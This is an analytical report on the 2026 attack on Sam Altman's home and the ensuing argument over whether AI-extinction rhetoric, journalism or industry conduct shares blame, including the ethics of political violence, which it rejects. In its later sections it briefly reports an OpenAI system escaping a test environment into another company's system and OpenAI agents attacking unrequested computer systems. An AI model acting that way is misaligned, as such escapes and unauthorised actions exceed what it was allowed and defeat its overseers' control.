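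Altman argued that power over AI "cannot be too concentrated", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend*. He said the democratic process had to remain "more powerful than companies", even if it was slow and messy.

Altman then wrote that he was not proud of being "conflict-averse", which had caused "great pain for me and OpenAI", or of how he had behaved in the dispute with the board that dismissed him in 2023. He called himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation" and apologised to people he had hurt. He wrote that OpenAI was no longer a start-up and needed to be more predictable. He was proud of having refused Elon Musk the "unilateral control" Musk had wanted over the company. Here Altman was also giving his side of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Musk had asked for Altman's removal as chief executive. The case was about to go to trial, and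 OpenAI later won it.

Altman explained the bitter fights within the industry by comparing artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the magic ring in J.R.R. Tolkien's novel *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over others and corrupts those who want it. PC Gamer quoted him as saying that AGI has a "ring of power" effect and "makes people do crazy things". His solution was "for no one to have the ring". He thought companies should share the technology widely, giving individuals more power and keeping democratic institutions in charge. OpenAI would be "a voice and a stakeholder" but would not "have all the power".

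PC Gamer asked why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder at all if the aim was to democratise AI. The comparison with Tolkien's ring also has a problem, because nobody in the story can use the ring safely and the heroes win by destroying it, which is closer to Stop AI's programme than to Altman's.

He ended by saying he sympathised with "anti-technology sentiments" and welcomed "good-faith criticism and debate". In the meantime, he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and to have "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".

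### What the New Yorker reported

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote the profile, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" Farrow is best known for investigating sexual assault allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein. The article is about 16,000 words long, according to the introduction to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), an interview with both writers. Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people and studied internal documents. They also spoke to Altman more than 12 times, according to *The New Yorker’s investigation into Sam Altman* (2026) in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks.

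The main allegation is that Altman has repeatedly misled people he worked with. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), a summary published the same day as the article, reported that people close to Altman had privately doubted whether he could be trusted to run OpenAI or lead the development of such an important technology. Farrow and Marantz drew on memos by staff including Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, and described the contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Shopifreaks quoted Amodei's view at the time that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

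Both men now lead competitors of OpenAI, but they made these notes while they worked at OpenAI. The notes are therefore better evidence of what senior colleagues thought than anything they might say about a rival today. Sutskever's position is complicated because he sat on the board that dismissed Altman and then said he regretted his part in it.

Information Age reported that the New Yorker profile included the phrase "pathological liar" and that several OpenAI employees had called Altman "sociopathic". These are opinions about his character, not medical findings. NonZero Newsletter noted that many of the people who accused him of duplicity were anonymous.

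Farrow and Marantz also asked why Altman, who had founded OpenAI on the promise of putting safety first, seemed to have changed his mind. One of their examples was the Pentagon agreement, which Altman announced days after publicly supporting Anthropic's position in the dispute. According to a description on Podcast Guru of a podcast with the two writers, they found "no smoking gun". They argue that so many people have made similar complaints about Altman that giving him this much power is dangerous. This is a reasonable argument about trust, but weaker as proof of any particular lie.

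According to The Decoder, many of the profile's most critical details came from Altman's own conversations with the reporters, including an admission that his "vibes" did not match traditional thinking about AI safety. His apology in the blog post was partly a reply to the profile, though it did not address the charge that he deceived people. Shopifreaks said Farrow and Marantz portrayed him as a people-pleaser who tells others what they want to hear, and the apology's term, "conflict-averse", is a kinder name for much the same trait.

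On the day the profile appeared, OpenAI published economic proposals that included a four-day working week, higher taxes on capital gains, and a public fund to give every citizen a share in the growth from AI. Mother Jones (2026) said the profile might be the most thorough examination of Altman so far. Marcus, a longstanding critic of Altman, argued in the newsletter post *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that it greatly strengthened the case against trusting Altman. The blog post *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026) defended him, calling the article a rehash of the board's old complaint that he was not "consistently candid" and a missed chance to report on AI's effects on the economy.

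### Did the profile lead to the attack?

Altman wrote the post within hours of the fire, when he could have known very little about the attacker. It was understandable for him to guess that the attack was connected to the most hostile piece published about him that week.

The dates suggest that the profile did not prompt the attack. It came out on 6 April, the same day Moreno-Gama checked into a San Francisco hotel. If he drove from the Houston area, as prosecutors say he planned to, he left before the profile was published. Prosecutors also believe he wrote the document before leaving Texas, which would mean he had chosen Altman as a target before he could have read the profile.

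His hostility to AI executives predated the New Yorker profile. He had made his private remark about "Luigi-ing" executives by late January, and his Substack essays, all published by the end of March, reportedly included serious accusations against Altman.

The profile is also a poor match for Moreno-Gama's motive, because Farrow and Marantz mainly examined whether Altman is honest. Moreno-Gama's main concern was human extinction, and someone with his views would want OpenAI to stop even if Altman were completely honest.

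The article may still have affected him at the last stage, but no known evidence shows that he read it. He spent most of the four days between its publication and the attack in northern California, while the profile was getting a lot of attention, and it could have made him more determined. The published parts of the document do not mention it, however, and nobody has reported that he posted about it or discussed it with anyone. The full document or records from his phone could change this, though a search for the article would show only that he knew about it. Investigators would need more, such as a message about his plans, to show that it influenced him.

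The person who warned Altman on 9 April claimed more broadly that the profile made things "more dangerous" for him. That could be true even if Moreno-Gama never saw the profile, because other people might have reacted to it. The warning came before the attack, but the attack does not show that the profile increased the danger. A count of threats against Altman before and after 6 April would be a better test, but neither he nor OpenAI is known to have released one.

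Some news outlets nevertheless repeated the connection between the profile and the attack. Information Age wrote that Altman's house had been attacked twice "just days after" the profile, counting the gunfire as an attack. The Decoder originally described the profile as the article that "allegedly triggered" the firebombing. After Moreno-Gama's posts came to light, it updated the story with a headline that attributed the attack to fear of extinction.

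### The reaction to the post

Altman had partly backed down by the next day. An editor at Transformer, a newsletter about AI, had pointed out that he was implying that a piece of critical journalism was responsible for the attack. Wong reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* that Altman replied on X that he regretted some of his wording. The Decoder reported that he called "incendiary" a "bad word choice" after a "tough day". Neither report mentions him withdrawing the larger suggestion that the article had made him less safe.

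A second Mother Jones article (2026) took Altman's appeal to de-escalate "tactics" as a sign that he thought investigations like the New Yorker's were deliberately dishonest and led to violence. That one word is weak evidence for this reading, since he could have meant the tactics of protesters or rival companies, and The Decoder understood him to be addressing the AI industry. Mother Jones's parent company is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the magazine disclosed in its earlier article.

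The line about explosions gives the objection a better basis. Altman was asking for fewer literal explosions, like the firebomb, and fewer figurative ones, which presumably meant the profile. Journalists had good reason to dislike that comparison. Examining powerful people is part of their work, and an executive who can present unwelcome reporting as a physical danger has an effective way to discourage it. Altman may not have intended this, and he had just been through a frightening night.

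Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, made the most substantial criticism in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. He called the violence morally wrong and was "tempted to leave it there" because Altman was writing after a traumatic event. He agreed with much of the post, including the parts about democracy, but wrote that its call for calm "does ring hollow" from someone who had spent years raising the alarm.

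Newton quoted a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2025 Altman had compared the effort to build it to the Manhattan Project. Newton argued that if those warnings were sincere, people were bound to become alarmed eventually, and that it was unclear what calmer rhetoric would sound like. Altman could answer that someone can describe a serious danger without attacking the people involved. But his 2026 post doesn't draw that distinction clearly, and he was complaining about an article on his honesty, not about predictions of extinction.

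Newton also compared Altman's support for democratic control with OpenAI's record on legislation. The company lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for the most advanced AI that the governor vetoed, and tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act. During the debate over SB 53, a California law on AI transparency, it had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to a nonprofit advocate's home while investigating whether Musk was behind some of its nonprofit critics. More recently, it supported an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm caused by its models if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

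Newton conceded that lobbying is, to some extent, working within the democratic process. A company can oppose a bill and still accept that legislators make the final decision. His criticism is strongest on the Illinois bill, because there OpenAI was supporting limits on its own accountability while its chief executive was arguing that companies should have less power than voters.

OpenAI did not consistently follow Altman's advice about rhetoric either. Newton's newsletter also covered a staff memo by Denise Dresser, the company's chief revenue officer, who wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, responded that OpenAI's leaders should stop "caricaturing" their competitor. The memo was about business, not violence, but it was part of the kind of industry feud that Altman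 had just blamed on the ring.

### What Altman and OpenAI did next

On the day of the attack, OpenAI thanked the police for their response, according to *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested* (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026). On 13 April, a spokesperson said there was "no place in our democracy for violence against anyone", whichever AI lab they worked for and whichever side of the debate they were on, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The statement did not mention the press. Later that week, Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, blamed "doomers" (om.co, 2026).

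Altman stayed in public life after the attack. A photograph in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says his highly disciplined daily routine* (Munis, 2026) shows him and his husband at an awards ceremony in Santa Monica on 18 April, eight days after the fire. In a later interview with TIME, he rejected a "caricature" of himself as a reckless leader interested only in growth, according to *Sam Altman totally gets it* (ThePrint, 2026).

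By September his own warnings had become more urgent. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he argued that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a convincing case that people could control it. He said OpenAI's biggest wake-up call came when one of its systems escaped a test environment and entered another company's system. He also said that more people were now facing these questions and that he was "mostly grateful" for a conversation the world was "overdue for". His comments are consistent with his condemnation of violence in April, but they also support Newton's point that public alarm was a natural response to what AI companies were telling people.

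Less is known about how OpenAI changed its security. Altman already had guards at home. Mother Jones found the company advertising corporate security jobs on 11 April, a day after the attack, so OpenAI may well have planned at least some of the hiring beforehand. The Information's *Silicon Valley Embraces New Breed of Bodyguards After Altman Attack, AI Backlash* reported that security firms' business was booming.

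OpenAI has not disclosed what it spends on protecting Altman, according to Moneywise. Amazon spent $1.1 million on security for its chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024 on Mark Zuckerberg and his family. Companies were increasing their security spending before the attack. More than a third of the large American companies in the S&P 500 reported paying for executives' security in 2024, up from about a quarter in the previous four years.

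Public companies in the United States generally have to report security spending as part of their executives' pay. OpenAI was still private in June, when Munis wrote that it was preparing to go public. A stock market listing could therefore reveal what it pays to protect Altman.

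## The dispute over who was to blame

Altman first pointed to a magazine article. Two days later, on 12 April, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, blamed the people who warn that AI could cause human extinction, and others in industry and the press soon did the same. Krishnan wrote on X that "doomers" should take "a serious look at what they have helped incite". According to Political Bytes (2026), a news digest, he added that they should not just rely on saying "we condemn this and have said this is not the rational response". In another post he called the attack "the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'", as Wright (2026) reported in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*. He was misquoting the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI.

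OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told the San Francisco Standard that week that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences", Gizmodo reported. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but she did not say whose she meant. Altman had been more generous than Lehane to the industry's critics, writing in his post of 10 April that much of their criticism "comes from sincere concern about the incredibly high stakes of this technology".

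None of these people set out the accusation in full, but it seems to rest on four claims:

1. Moreno-Gama believed that AI would kill everyone.
2. He took this belief from public campaigners.
3. The way they talk about extinction made violence more likely.
4. They therefore bear some responsibility for the attack, or should at least speak differently.

Good evidence supports the first two claims, although the second leaves out what AI companies themselves have said. The third is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is true of this attack. The fourth combines an accusation with advice, and the advice is much easier to defend.

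### Belief and illness

Hardly anyone disputes that the suspect was motivated by fear that AI would cause human extinction. The document's second part is about "our impending extinction", and even writers with no sympathy for the AI industry accepted this motive. Karpf, a political communication scholar and frequent critic of Silicon Valley, wrote that the suspect appeared to be "an Existential Risk guy".

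The main alternative view is that mental illness explains the attack better than ideology does. The San Francisco Public Defender's Office said Moreno-Gama was experiencing acute mental illness at the time, KQED reported. Yudkowsky made a more general version of the argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), an essay published within days of the attack. He wrote that no movement's leaders can restrain everyone "given base rates of mental illness in the population".

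The two explanations are compatible. Illness could help explain why Moreno-Gama attacked someone when thousands of people with the same fear have not. Illness does much less to explain why he went to the home of OpenAI's chief executive, which his beliefs about AI easily explain.

Illness does not clearly absolve the campaigners either. Weiss-Blatt, their most persistent critic, told Goldman that she was worried about where radicalisation leads "especially for the most vulnerable". Speakers who know that a large audience will include a few unstable people have a reason to take some care. But the same applies to anyone who speaks to a large audience about war, abortion or immigration, and few people think they should all stop speaking.

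### Where he got the idea

The best evidence for the second claim is Moreno-Gama's own account. He told Longview in January that the arguments of Yudkowsky, Tegmark and Leahy had drawn him in. Weiss-Blatt studied Moreno-Gama's Discord posts and concluded, in a passage Wright quoted, that he had gone through "a long radicalization process shaped by 'AI existential risk' rhetoric".

Krishnan's version is weaker because he blamed a particular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Karpf did too, writing that the suspect had "read Eliezer Yudkowsky's book and took it too seriously". When the book came out in September 2025, Moreno-Gama had already been on PauseAI's server for more than a year, and in the interview he talked about Yudkowsky's videos. He may have read the book later, but it is unlikely to have first convinced him.

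Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* made a much broader claim, that the movement's "followers" were now acting on its ideas. It based this partly on two attacks in one weekend, but one of them was the gunfire of 12 April, which nobody has tied to AI, and the other was the act of one man. The article also gave the wrong place for the arrests and the guns.

A more serious problem with the second claim is that AI executives had spread the idea too, not just campaigners. Gizmodo pointed out that they had testified to Congress about how frightening their technology was, "practically begging for regulation", while trying to sell it to the government. Now the same executives were telling everyone to calm down. Altman had written about the danger as early as 2015 and signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Someone who wondered whether Yudkowsky's argument was a crank's theory could find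 that the people building AI took it seriously.

This probably made the campaigners more convincing in general, but it does not show that the companies persuaded Moreno-Gama, who named three people outside the large AI companies when he explained his views. The second claim is therefore roughly right about him, but an account of how the belief became respectable has to include Altman and his competitors.

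Lehane partly accepted this. He also said that AI companies "need to do a much better job" of talking about the technology (Angelo, 2026). *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* linked the wider backlash to executives' forecasts of job losses. People can resent being told they will lose their jobs without having any view on superintelligence, so the forecasts help explain why many people dislike AI companies. They don't explain this attack well, because the published parts of Moreno-Gama's writings are about extinction.

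### Did the wording make violence more likely?

Weiss-Blatt made the most careful version of the third claim, telling Goldman that young, anxious people looking for a purpose "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence". Her example was a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US displays a sign with the message that humanity could not survive AI smarter than people. Weiss-Blatt said Elmore was "never advocating violence" but was "raising the stakes about doom".

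This has some merit, because a person who thinks that everyone they love will soon die has a stronger motive for drastic action than a person who thinks their electricity bill will rise. But the sign mostly states what Elmore believes, and it is hard to see how she could have made the same point without being alarming. Anyone who objects to the wording should identify something a speaker could change while still giving the warning.

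Speakers can choose how much certainty to express, whether to present executives as villains, and whether to tell frightened listeners what they can usefully do. Elmore's sign can be criticized for presenting a disputed forecast as fact. Yudkowsky is harsh about AI companies' founders, whom he calls "blind to difficulties", but he also argues that removing any one of them would change nothing, because others would take over the work. Moreno-Gama's essay gives individuals a much bigger role, referring to a "few insecure men at the top".

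#### The airstrike sentence

Critics have most often cited a sentence from Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME. He proposed an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems and said governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the days after the attack, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, debated John Alioto, an AI engineer, on whether this was incitement. They also disagreed about what Yudkowsky's position was.

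Yudkowsky replied that he had plainly meant governments enforcing a treaty, and "absolutely not some guy with a truck bomb". He wrote that he had been blunt on purpose because wars have started when one country failed to understand what another would fight over. He accused some opponents of inventing quotations in which he called for "nuking" data centres.

He is right about what the sentence means. A proposal that states enforce an agreement, with force as a last resort, does not invite individuals to attack anyone, just as support for NATO does not invite people to shoot at Russians. The critics could reply that a frightened reader may remember only that the danger is bad enough to justify bombs. That could happen, but nothing published suggests it happened here. Moreno-Gama is known to have mentioned only one model for his method, Mangione.

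#### Other words that could have pushed him

If words can push an unstable person towards violence, those words could also come from the campaigners' opponents. Yudkowsky accused some accelerationists, people who want AI to develop faster, of trying to goad those who fear extinction into violence, both before and after the attack. He thought they did so because violence would help their side politically. He conceded that most accelerationists don't do this, calling the offenders "bad apples and not a bad barrel". His claim about their motives is a guess, and nobody has shown that Moreno-Gama saw such taunts.

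Krishnan meant to criticise the book in his post, but he also told everyone who believes its argument that their belief logically leads to violence. Yudkowsky noticed that his critics in general were doing this, but he declined to accuse them of endangering anyone and said that they too had a right to speak. Still, anyone worried about unstable readers should be reluctant to tell them that firebombing a house would be logical.

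Wright, a journalist who writes about technology and foreign policy, suggested that Silicon Valley's politics might have influenced the attacker's state of mind as much as Yudkowsky's arguments, because people who fear AI see the industry using its money to prevent regulation. His main example was Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who favour AI regulation. The fund also backed a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. Wright also quoted Casey Newton's view that ordinary people think they have "no meaningful control" over AI.

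Wright's account fits Moreno-Gama's statement to Longview that people should exhaust peaceful means first. He might have become more willing to use violence if he thought rich opponents had blocked those means. But none of his published writings is known to mention lobbying or political donations. Wright presented his account as speculation, and it has less direct support than the claim that Yudkowsky persuaded Moreno-Gama that AI was dangerous.

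The companies' optimism may also contribute. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported a concern that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. An executive who says nobody can stop AI presumably wants people to adapt to it, but a listener who expects AI to be lethal will take this to mean that ordinary politics is useless. This is a reasonable hypothesis about Moreno-Gama, though again there is no direct evidence for it.

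#### Do campaign groups prevent violence?

PauseAI argues that groups like it make violence less likely. It said in its statement that the alternative to an organised peaceful movement is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". Lubrano, the Bath lecturer, said that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups.

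Moreno-Gama's case is at best a weak example of this. He found both groups, and both discouraged talk of violence, but he allegedly attacked Altman's home anyway. But a frightened 19-year-old who joined PauseAI, went on a march and calmed down would not make the news. An expert quoted by KRDO, a Colorado television station, said it was "not unusual" for movements like this to "produce a radical flank", a minority that favours more extreme methods. If so, the same groups could restrain many members while introducing a few to ideas that those few take much further.

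Moreno-Gama's fear of extinction very probably contributed to the attack, but one case cannot show whether gentler wording of the same fear would have prevented it.

### Cause, responsibility and prudence

Much of the argument in April was confused because people used "blame" to mean three different things. Wright separated them better than most. He thought it was fair to ask whether some kinds of speech make terrible acts more likely, and said the answer could help conscientious people choose their words. But he denied that people are morally responsible when others act on their words in ways they neither support nor meant to encourage.

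Causal contribution is the easiest to establish and implies the least, because someone can be one of the causes of a crime without being guilty of it. Moreno-Gama probably would not have attacked Altman's home if he had never come across the extinction argument, and by his own account campaigners introduced him to its most persuasive forms. But he also probably would not have done it if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

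Moral responsibility requires something more, such as wanting the violence or recklessly continuing when it was likely and easy to prevent. Wright's rule is a little too generous to speakers. A speaker who knew that a particular listener was about to attack someone, and kept telling him that the target was murdering his family, would deserve some blame even without wanting an attack.

The strongest argument that campaigners were reckless is that they had been warned five months earlier that someone who shared their fears might turn violent. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's co-founder, had threatened to murder people at its offices. "The warning signs were there all along," Weiss-Blatt told Goldman, and she asked how long the people "fueling AI panic" could expect to avoid responsibility.

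However, PauseAI and Stop AI both already had rules against violence, and Stop AI publicly warned that Kirchner might be dangerous and alerted AI companies' security staff. The groups also had little reason to single out Moreno-Gama, because he made his one explicit remark about attacking executives privately to a journalist. On the public evidence, PauseAI, Stop AI and Yudkowsky carry little or no moral responsibility for what he allegedly did.

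#### "A warning is true or false"

The campaigners' most important defence is that people should judge a warning by whether it is true. Yudkowsky mocked critics who seem to reason that the belief in extinction must be wrong because someone might use it to justify violence. He called this an appeal to consequences, the fallacy of rejecting a claim because its effects would be unpleasant. He pointed out that the laws of physics do not depend on whether a fact might upset someone.

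He gave a similar answer to people who call criticism of AI "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that is bound to provoke someone to violence eventually, though nobody can say who. He wrote that important speech should not be "held hostage to the whim of any madman". He added that AI was already dangerous enough for silence to have serious consequences, citing Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws in widely used software had alarmed people that spring.

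This argument works better against people who want the campaigners to stop than against people who ask them to be more careful. The median estimate researchers gave in 2023 was a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe on that scale, and the public needs to hear about even a risk of that size. But a geologist who rightly warns a town that a volcano may erupt still has to decide whether to put the chance at 5% or 95%, and whether to call the mayor a murderer. Yudkowsky can fairly answer that he thinks extinction is close to certain without a ban and that it would be dishonest to say otherwise, but he can still choose how he talks about the people he disagrees with.

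#### Were the condemnations sincere?

Krishnan also complained about campaigners condemning the attack as "not the rational response". According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, an anonymous X account called Accelerate Harder explained the objection by arguing that people worried about extinction mostly said violence would not work, which is different from not wanting it.

Some statements fit that description. The AI researcher David Krueger denounced violent attacks and said they would backfire. Soares argued that killing for a cause makes leaders feel like cowards if they then support that cause. Other statements clearly made a moral objection. On the day of the attack, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). PauseAI said that violence against anyone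 was "antithetical to everything we stand for". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular newsletter about AI, addressed the objection directly in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, writing, "It would be immoral even if it were effective."

Yudkowsky wrote that he emphasised the practical argument because only some readers would accept that good people do not do such things, while the fact that violence would not work is an answer for everyone. This seems sensible, since Moreno-Gama's stated doubts about violence in January were mostly practical and a purely moral appeal might not have reached someone like him. Condemning violence on practical grounds is therefore poor evidence of insincerity, but campaigners should make the moral point as well, if only because leaving it out lets people suspect that they have no moral objection.

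#### What careful speech would look like

Campaigners could choose to speak differently out of prudence, without admitting guilt. Three months before the attack, Dario Amodei had argued for care in discussing AI risk in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). He urged people to avoid "doomerism", which he defined as both believing that doom is inevitable and treating AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had become prominent, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

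Amodei's advice is good, although he has an interest in giving it because many of those campaigners want to close his company. Campaigners could easily say how uncertain they are, tell people what they can lawfully do, and avoid describing executives as monsters. Yudkowsky accepted a limited duty of this kind. He wrote that leaders have "some responsibility to ask their people to please behave themselves", but that nobody should expect them to succeed every time.

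The same advice applies to executives who forecast disaster while racing to build the technology, and to officials who describe a firebombing as logical.

### Was the blame a way to fight regulation?

PauseAI complained that a handful of commentators were using the attack to portray the whole AI safety movement as extremist, which it called "as opportunistic as it is wrong". Karpf, who is not part of that movement, said that political violence reliably leads to "a rush to vocally discredit" whatever movement people associate with it.

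The accusation had a ready audience. Five months before the attack, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public dislike of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Krishnan also worked on AI in Trump's White House. Lehane's job was to protect OpenAI's political interests, and the company's president was paying for a campaign against AI regulation.

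Krishnan and Lehane's argument may still be right, and they may have been sincerely angry that somebody had tried to burn down a colleague's home. The campaigners also have interests, since they would lose support if the public held them responsible. These interests are a reason to be suspicious when people use one man's crime to argue about the merits of regulation. Even if Yudkowsky's wording had caused the attack, that would not settle whether companies should have to test their models before releasing them.

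### What Altman and Amodei said in September

In September the heads of the two leading American AI companies started to sound more like the people their industry had been criticising. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The other was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

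Altman wrote the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). So the reports that Altman and Amodei both called for slower development are correct. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay.

Amodei's proposal was more modest than some headlines implied. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, described it as a call for a global slowdown, but Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted outside evaluators placed in every leading company, then shared limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman also said that pacing did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Amodei still thought that a pause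 had "made little sense" in 2023, when PauseAI began campaigning for one, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had said something similar. They warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI's progress.

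On 30 November, Altman wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). He also said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", a position that PauseAI and MIRI reject. Also on 30 November, Amodei called for a "speed limit" and said that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

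These statements came too late to have influenced Moreno-Gama, but they make part of the accusation very hard to defend. If it is irresponsible to tell the public that AI might escape human control, Altman and Amodei are now doing it too, to much larger audiences than PauseAI has. An OpenAI executive can still object to exaggerated certainty or personal attacks, but can hardly object to public warnings about that risk.

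The September statements give the campaigners only limited support. Amodei predicted enormous damage from rogue agents if development continued unchecked, which is a much weaker claim than that everyone will die. Some critics also distrusted his motives. Berkowitz reported that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya told his followers on X that Amodei was making a case to concentrate power in Anthropic. Someone who thinks that the companies and the campaigners are both exaggerating can consistently blame both. Lehane's April position is harder to defend now, because he blamed "doomers" for a fear that his own chief executive has since encouraged.

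### What the groups changed afterwards

The campaign groups changed less than their critics wanted. PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama but announced no new rules for its Discord server in its statement. It promised to "continue" moderating the server and argued that its earlier warning to him showed the existing system worked. That argument is only partly convincing, because he kept posting after the warning. Elmore told Goldman that her American group already vetted volunteers and tightly controlled its messages to avoid any association with extreme views.

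Stop AI had made its biggest change in 2025, when it removed both founders. After the attack, it restated its commitment to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". Some members worried that people would link them with the attack, Sizemore said, but the group kept planning protests at AI companies' headquarters.

The campaigners did condemn violence more often and more prominently. Yudkowsky wrote that leaders of the movement were begging their people not to be violent, as they had before, "but louder now". In his essay, he told "impressionable young people who may consider themselves humanity's defenders" that anyone taunting them to fight expected to benefit from it. Jeff Ladish, an AI safety researcher, asked anyone who respected him not to resort to violence, according to The AI Daily Brief.

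Yudkowsky did not soften his forecast. In the same essay he wrote that shutting down 5% of AI research would leave humanity "100% dead after slightly more time". He would presumably say that he had no reason to change it, since he had learned nothing new about AI from the attack.

Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in July, in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, that threats had made some technology executives rethink both their personal security and how they talk about their products.

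## Whether belief in AI extinction justifies violence

When Krishnan called the firebombing "the logical outcome" of the extinction argument, he did not explain the logic. Other critics came closer. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, an X user wrote that if Altman and other AI leaders are likely to cause human extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified". Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises:

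1. Human extinction is likely unless someone stops the development of advanced AI.
2. Attacking a developer would make extinction less likely.
3. An attack that makes extinction less likely is morally permissible.

Together, the three premises imply that attacking a developer is permissible, but the argument fails if any one of them is false. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone can still think that a firebomb would not help, or that throwing it would be wrong even if it did. Because violence needs a justification, the ordinary rule against attacking people still applies if this argument fails and nobody offers a better one.

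Some critics argue that anyone who really believed AI threatens human extinction would support violence, so campaigners who condemn it cannot really believe this. Mowshowitz described this as a trap in which campaigners are dismissed as dangerous if they support violence and as insincere if they reject it. A comment on the online post *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it* calls this a weak argument in any debate, because it works only if several unstated premises are true.

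Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first premise, and the typical AI researcher thinks extinction is much less likely than MIRI does. The other two premises matter most for people who accept the first.

### Would an attack make extinction less likely?

Yudkowsky accepts the first premise about as firmly as anyone, but he rejects the second. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argued that the race would continue even if particular people or companies dropped out. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it would have used, because Nvidia, the main supplier, cannot make enough to meet demand. An attack on one data centre would leave the others running, including those abroad.

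OpenAI's board ran something like this experiment on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. He was back in charge by 22 November. In the meantime, Anthropic had released a new version of Claude, and OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's voice feature to all its free users.

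Altman's five-day absence was too short to show what a longer one would have done, and the employees' loyalty suggests that he mattered a great deal to OpenAI. But if he had stayed away, much of the work would probably have moved to Microsoft. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not keep him out, let alone slow the industry down.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the attacker might have wanted to frighten executives to make running an AI company less attractive. This rationale is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on any one person being irreplaceable. But so far, executives have responded to threats by hiring guards and thinking about how they describe their products. No company is known to have slowed its research because of threats. When Amodei and Altman called for slower development in September, they cited the dangers of the technology.

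Yudkowsky's argument has a gap here. He wrote that stopping a small part of AI research would only postpone extinction slightly, but people who campaign for a pause value extra time, and even a short delay could be worth something to them if it allowed governments to agree on a treaty. The second premise therefore also depends on how an attack affects the chance of a treaty.

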